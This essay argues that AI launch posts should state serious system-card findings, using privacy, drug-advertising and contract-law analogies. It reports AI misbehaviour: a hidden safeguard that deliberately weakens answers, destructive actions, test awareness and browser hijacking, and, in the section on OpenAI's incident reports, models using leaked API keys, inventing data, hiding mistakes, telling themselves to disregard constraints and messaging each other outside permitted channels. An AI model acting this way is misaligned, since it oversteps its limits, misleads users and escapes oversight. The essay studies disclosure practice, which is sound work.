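The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires organizations to explain how they use personal data both comprehensively and concisely. European regulators addressed the conflict between these requirements in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2018), which recommends layered notices. A short first layer links to the details so that readers don't suffer "information fatigue".

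The first layer should identify the organization, its purposes and the person's rights. It should also cover whatever affects the person most and whatever could surprise them. For example, a supermarket's app that sold customers' shopping records to insurers would need to disclose those sales in the first layer, but it could explain later that it stores addresses for deliveries.

The surprise rule is useful because it covers findings that affect few people. Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected very few customers but would have surprised almost all of them. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't.

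WP29 also wrote that the layers must not conflict, and that pages nested several clicks deep don't count as a layered notice. It advised organizations to avoid words like "may", "might" and "some" unless they can justify them, and suggested testing drafts on users.

Its advice on changes is stricter than what AI companies do now. An organization should announce a significant change in a message devoted to it, separate from marketing, and just telling people to keep checking the notice is unfair. When Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible, it told reporters and posted on X but did not update the launch post.

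A layered notice helps people who stop at the first layer, because that layer already contains what matters most to them. It doesn't make people read the lower layers. Most participants in the NameDrop experiments never opened the privacy policy, and a better first page wouldn't have changed the policy's contents. Privacy notices are also easier to write frankly than launch posts, since nobody expects a privacy notice to sell the product.

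### Drug advertisements and the major risks

Drug advertisements have to sell the product, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires those for prescription drugs to strike a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. A company can't present the benefits prominently and then hurry through the side effects. Under a rule that took effect in 2024, television advertisements must state the major risks in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner, aloud and in text on the screen.

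The FDA treats the remaining risks differently in print and on television. A print advertisement has to summarize all the risks on the drug's label, which often takes a full page of small type. Because reading that page aloud would take several minutes, broadcasters may state only the major risks if they make "adequate provision" for viewers to get the rest. In guidance from the late 1990s, the FDA accepted a combination of a toll-free number, a web address, a print advertisement and a suggestion to ask a doctor.

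This resembles the AI companies' defense, because the advertisement is short and the full information is available elsewhere. However, the advertisement itself always had to include the major risks. A launch post that leaves a model's most serious faults to the system card would fail even the lenient version of the rule.

The lenient version may not last, because in September 2025 the FDA announced that it would write a rule to end the allowance, which it called a loophole that companies had used to conceal safety risks. The announcement didn't change the regulation, since the agency first has to propose a rule and consider public comments.

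Requiring an announcement to list every finding could backfire. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) found that people judged a drug's side effects less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor ones alongside the serious ones. People seem to average the risks instead of adding them up. This is a good reason for AI companies to put a few serious findings in the launch post and leave the rest in the card.

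### Red ink and a red hand

English contract law also requires more notice for harsher terms. In Spurling v Bradshaw (1956), a warehouse relied on a clause in its paperwork that excused it from liability for a customer's damaged barrels of orange juice. Lord Justice Denning remarked that some clauses would need to be in red ink, with a red hand pointing to them, to give enough notice. The warehouse won anyway, partly because the customer had received many similar documents from it before.

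The red hand mattered more in Interfoto v Stiletto (1988). Stiletto, an advertising agency, borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from Interfoto, a picture library. The delivery note had nine printed conditions, and nobody at Stiletto seems to have read them. One set a fee of £5 a day for each transparency kept longer than two weeks, far more than other libraries charged. Stiletto returned the transparencies 14 days late, and Interfoto billed it £3,783.50, including tax.

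The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the fee. Interfoto had provided the condition in plain print, on a single sheet that would have taken a minute or two to read, but had done nothing to draw attention to such an unusual and costly term. The court instead awarded Interfoto a reasonable charge of £3.50 per transparency per week.

These cases are about whether a term binds a customer, not whether an announcement misleads the public, so an English court wouldn't apply them to a launch post. But their reasoning is still relevant. Publishing an ordinary finding in the system card may be enough, while a grave or unexpected one needs more prominent notice, closer to the red hand. The orange juice case also supports companies somewhat, because specialists who have read many system cards need less help finding things in them than first-time readers do.

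### A short test for launch posts

Together, these rules suggest a test that a company could apply before publishing:

- **No contradictions:** the launch post agrees with the card, and a company that corrects one also corrects the other.
- **Findings that change minds:** the post includes any finding that would change what its readers believe or do, including one that would surprise them.
- **Prominence by gravity:** the more serious the finding, the earlier and more plainly the post states it.
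- **Exact links:** a claim about safety links to the passage that supports or limits it, not to the cover of the card.

The second requirement is the hardest to apply, because companies and critics will disagree about what would change a reader's mind. A company could test this by showing a draft to 50 people like its intended readers and asking, for example, how likely the model is to delete their files by mistake. It would then show them the finding from the card and ask again. If many people change their answers a good deal, the finding belongs in the post.

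Exact links are the easiest to provide. Browser attacks have their own section in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, 5.2.2.3, and an employee could link to it in a few seconds.

The test has a serious weakness. It covers only what a company has already found and published, so a company that never looks for faults can pass easily.

### Rewriting two passages about Fable 5

In the Anthropic launch post, the main paragraph on how the safeguards work has 91 words. It contains the promise to inform users, along with some praise for Opus 4.8. A version that passed the test on launch day, when the fourth safeguard was still hidden, might have read:

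> When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells you. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they turn this fallback on. More than 95% of sessions involve no switch to Opus 4.8. Under a fourth safeguard, Fable 5 may give you a deliberately weaker answer if you ask for help developing frontier AI models, and we won't tell you. We expect this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic (system card, section 1.5).

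This version fixes both contradictions with the card and discloses the hidden safeguard in 89 words, two fewer than the original. Most of the space came from cutting the 29-word sentence praising Opus 4.8. Restoring that sentence would bring the total to 118.

The third sentence is useful partly because few companies would want to publish it. If Anthropic's communications team had been asked to write "we won't tell you" in a launch post, someone might have questioned the policy before the public did.

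Correcting the announcement became much easier after Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Anthropic could have added "or frontier AI development" to the list of areas that trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, with a short explanation below.

The paragraph on alignment, where Anthropic called misaligned behavior "low", has 82 words. Anthropic could have written:

> **Alignment.** Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. In our automated assessment, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to Opus 4.8. But it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a task, such as deleting files, and in one test did so more often than Opus 4.8 (system card, section 6.3.1). It also shows significant awareness of being tested, which makes these results less certain (6.5.1). Attempts to hijack it while browsing succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8.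 New safeguards stopped these attacks in tests, and we plan to deploy them (5.2.2.3).

The new paragraph is 100 words, 18 more than the original. It keeps Anthropic's reassuring result and adds that a fix was on the way, because leaving out good news that bears on a warning would also mislead people. The sentence on awareness matters because a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better. Anthropic wrote in the card's executive summary that rates of this awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized", so a reader who sees only "low" doesn't know how much to rely on it.

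The rewrite leaves out two findings on purpose. The staged sabotage result takes too much explaining for a launch post, though a separate safety overview would have room for it. The poor results on self-harm mostly concerned developers using the API, so those results fit better in the API documentation. Another editor could reasonably include either finding.

Neither passage covers the most serious finding, which was about biological weapons. Under the third requirement, it belongs near the top of the post, and Anthropic already warns in the third paragraph that people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity. The company could have added another 20 words there: "We are much less sure than with earlier models that it falls below our danger threshold for novel biological weapons."

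Together, the three changes would have added 36 words to the post, or less than 2 percent of its length, so lack of space is a poor excuse for these omissions. The commercial cost might be significant, because some customers would read the new sentences and choose another model.

### When the headline is the alarming part

A fair standard also has to apply when a company's headline message is more frightening than its evidence. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic had built something too dangerous to sell.

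Anthropic did report alarming evidence in the system card. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had run such a check.

The card also contained more reassuring findings. Anthropic concluded on page 14 that catastrophic risks "remain low". It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every measure, though it warned that the model's rare misbehavior could be very concerning. Anthropic explained in a footnote on page 13 that its safety policy hadn't required it to withhold the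 model.

None of this contradicts the headline, since a model can be a serious hacking threat without posing much risk of a biological catastrophe. But the abstract on page 3 reports the leap in capabilities and the decision to restrict access, but not that the overall risk was low. Many readers would have thought differently about the announcement if they had known this, so under the second requirement it would belong on the first page. The footnote deserved more prominence too, because people who hear that a company is withholding a model may assume the model crossed a formal danger threshold.

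*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The alarm was therefore partly justified, but an announcement that treated finding and exploiting flaws as a single leap went beyond the public evidence.

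Anthropic could have described the two abilities separately and given the evidence for each. Epoch AI's review didn't exist at the time of the announcement, but Anthropic could link to it now. The first requirement concerns a company's own documents, but a company that takes the test seriously would also update its announcement when good outside evidence arrives.

A company can gain from alarming people as well as from reassuring them, because a model that is too dangerous to release also sounds powerful. False alarms can distract people from more likely attacks and make the next warning less believable. But false reassurance is worse when the danger is great and uncertain, because it may lead people to skip a precaution they can't take later, while people can relax after a false alarm. An adequate announcement should therefore neither exaggerate nor understate the danger, and a company that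 can't tell how large the danger is should say so instead of choosing the calmer description.

### Would companies respond by publishing less?

The most serious objection to the test is that it penalizes companies whose cards are frank enough to reveal a gap. If every frank disclosure leads to a hostile headline, sensible companies will disclose less, and researchers will lose information they rely on.

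Goldman, who raised this worry after the blackmail headlines about Claude Opus 4, also gave two examples of rivals disclosing less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. An AI governance expert had called Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and "worrisome".

These examples suggest that some companies disclose little even when nobody has punished a competitor for candor. Both came before the backlash, so they don't show that it caused companies to hold back. Michael Gerstenhaber of Anthropic told Goldman that the company hoped to create a "race to the top", in which its openness would put pressure on other labs, but the two rivals' cards that spring gave little sign of this.

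Anthropic doesn't seem to have retreated from disclosure. In April 2026, eleven months after the blackmail headlines, it published about 245 pages on Mythos Preview, its first card for a model that wasn't generally on sale. Only three weeks after the Fable 5 backlash in June, it published a card for Claude Sonnet 5. In the summary, Anthropic rated the risk from the model's own misbehavior as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". It then published cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Fable 5.1, with its raised risk estimate.

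This evidence is encouraging but limited. Anthropic promotes itself as caring about safety, so it has more to lose from silence than its competitors do. Outsiders who count pages can't see which findings an editor removed. New laws in California and Europe also took effect during this period, and Anthropic might have published less without them.

Those laws set a low minimum for disclosing everyday faults. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how often attackers can hijack a browsing assistant or how a model responds to a user who mentions self-harm. Companies publish most such results voluntarily, so punishing disclosure could do the most damage here.

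Suppose Anthropic tells customers in a launch post that Fable 5 is thirteen times as easy to hijack while browsing as its predecessor, and a competitor never runs the test. A careless buyer may choose the competitor, whose model could be worse, and Anthropic would lose sales because it measured and disclosed the problem. The test can't solve this by itself, and neither can any rule that compares a company only with its own documents.

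Critics can reduce the damage by saying which failures are worse. A company deserves the most criticism if it never tests for an obvious danger or hides the result, less if it reports the result only on page 97, and less still if it also puts the result in its launch post. Buyers can apply the same ranking by asking every supplier for its browsing result and treating "we didn't measure that" as a bad answer.

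It also helps to criticize the launch post rather than the card. Critics who quote the card to attack it teach companies to write vaguer cards. They can instead quote it to ask for one more sentence in the launch post, which the company can easily add, at least if doing so won't lose it many customers.

### OpenAI's separate incident reports

A company can also publish a troubling finding on a separate page, with its own title and date, so that readers don't have to search for it in a long card. OpenAI began doing this in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and further press reports of its agents misbehaving online. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents, not only the general properties of its models.

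OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on September 16 with six reports. All six concerned unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, explained:

- One model added unauthorized instructions to the summaries it writes to keep track of a long task. Some of these told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
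- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so.
- While answering questions about company earnings, a model searched public code for leaked API keys (passwords that let software use a service) and used one it found. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites so that they could cite it.
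- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to pass messages to one another.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting services to share it among themselves, although their instructions allowed only local files.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a fairly detailed procedure for later cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, will take longer. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

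Separate reports solve much of the problem of buried findings. A reporter can understand and link to a single incident, and Fried and Sabin described all six on the day OpenAI published them. Researchers also get a dated record that doesn't depend on a product launch. The timing also gives some evidence against the main objection, because here bad publicity led a company to disclose more.

The reports also have shortcomings. OpenAI introduced them as behavior it had observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin found the earliest incident dated from October, about eleven months before. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the incident long after it happened. Someone who read only the introduction would still think the problems were more recent than they were, which is a small example of the gap the reports were meant to close.

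The system is also voluntary. OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, and it can delay details for legal or security reasons. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed yet and that the company hoped to help shape one. Until there is one, outsiders can't tell whether a month without reported incidents means nothing went wrong.

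A page of incident reports doesn't correct a reassuring announcement either, because most people who see the announcement won't visit the page. But the page makes a correction easy to write. A launch post could include the sentence "our models have hidden mistakes during training" with a link to the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Security and secrecy

Companies can object that a frank launch post would help attackers. If Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 was easy to hijack while it browsed the web, more people might have tried to hijack it.

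The objection that a warning in the post would help attackers is weak when the finding is already in the card. Skilled attackers are among the people most likely to read page 97, so leaving the finding out of the post mostly keeps it from customers who need to protect themselves. A more prominent warning might reach some less skilled attackers, but the post can state the weakness without describing the method. If a fix is nearly ready, the company can also delay the browsing feature until it has deployed the fix.

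The objection is strong for details that are too dangerous to publish anywhere, such as the exact steps of an attack that still works. The company should keep these out of both documents, along with any reassurance they would undermine. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples that lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring, but it could still have told readers that they had that effect.

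### Too many warnings

People may also stop paying attention if every launch post contains warnings. The drug study provides some experimental evidence for this worry, and the European regulators had it in mind when they recommended layers. Goldman pointed out that frightening headlines can mislead too, if they make people wonder every time they use a chatbot whether it is plotting against them.

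The test limits this by requiring only findings that would change readers' minds. A generic sentence such as "AI can make mistakes" would fail because readers have seen it too often to learn anything from it. Comparisons with the previous model work better. Customers who read "easier to hijack while browsing than Opus 4.8" learn what has changed since the model they were using, and the company can drop the sentence once it has fixed the problem.

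A company that follows the test will sometimes have little to warn people about. In the summary of the card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". If the rest of the card supports this statement, the launch post could repeat it and link to the evidence. Readers would have more reason to believe it if the company had told them in previous announcements when something got worse.
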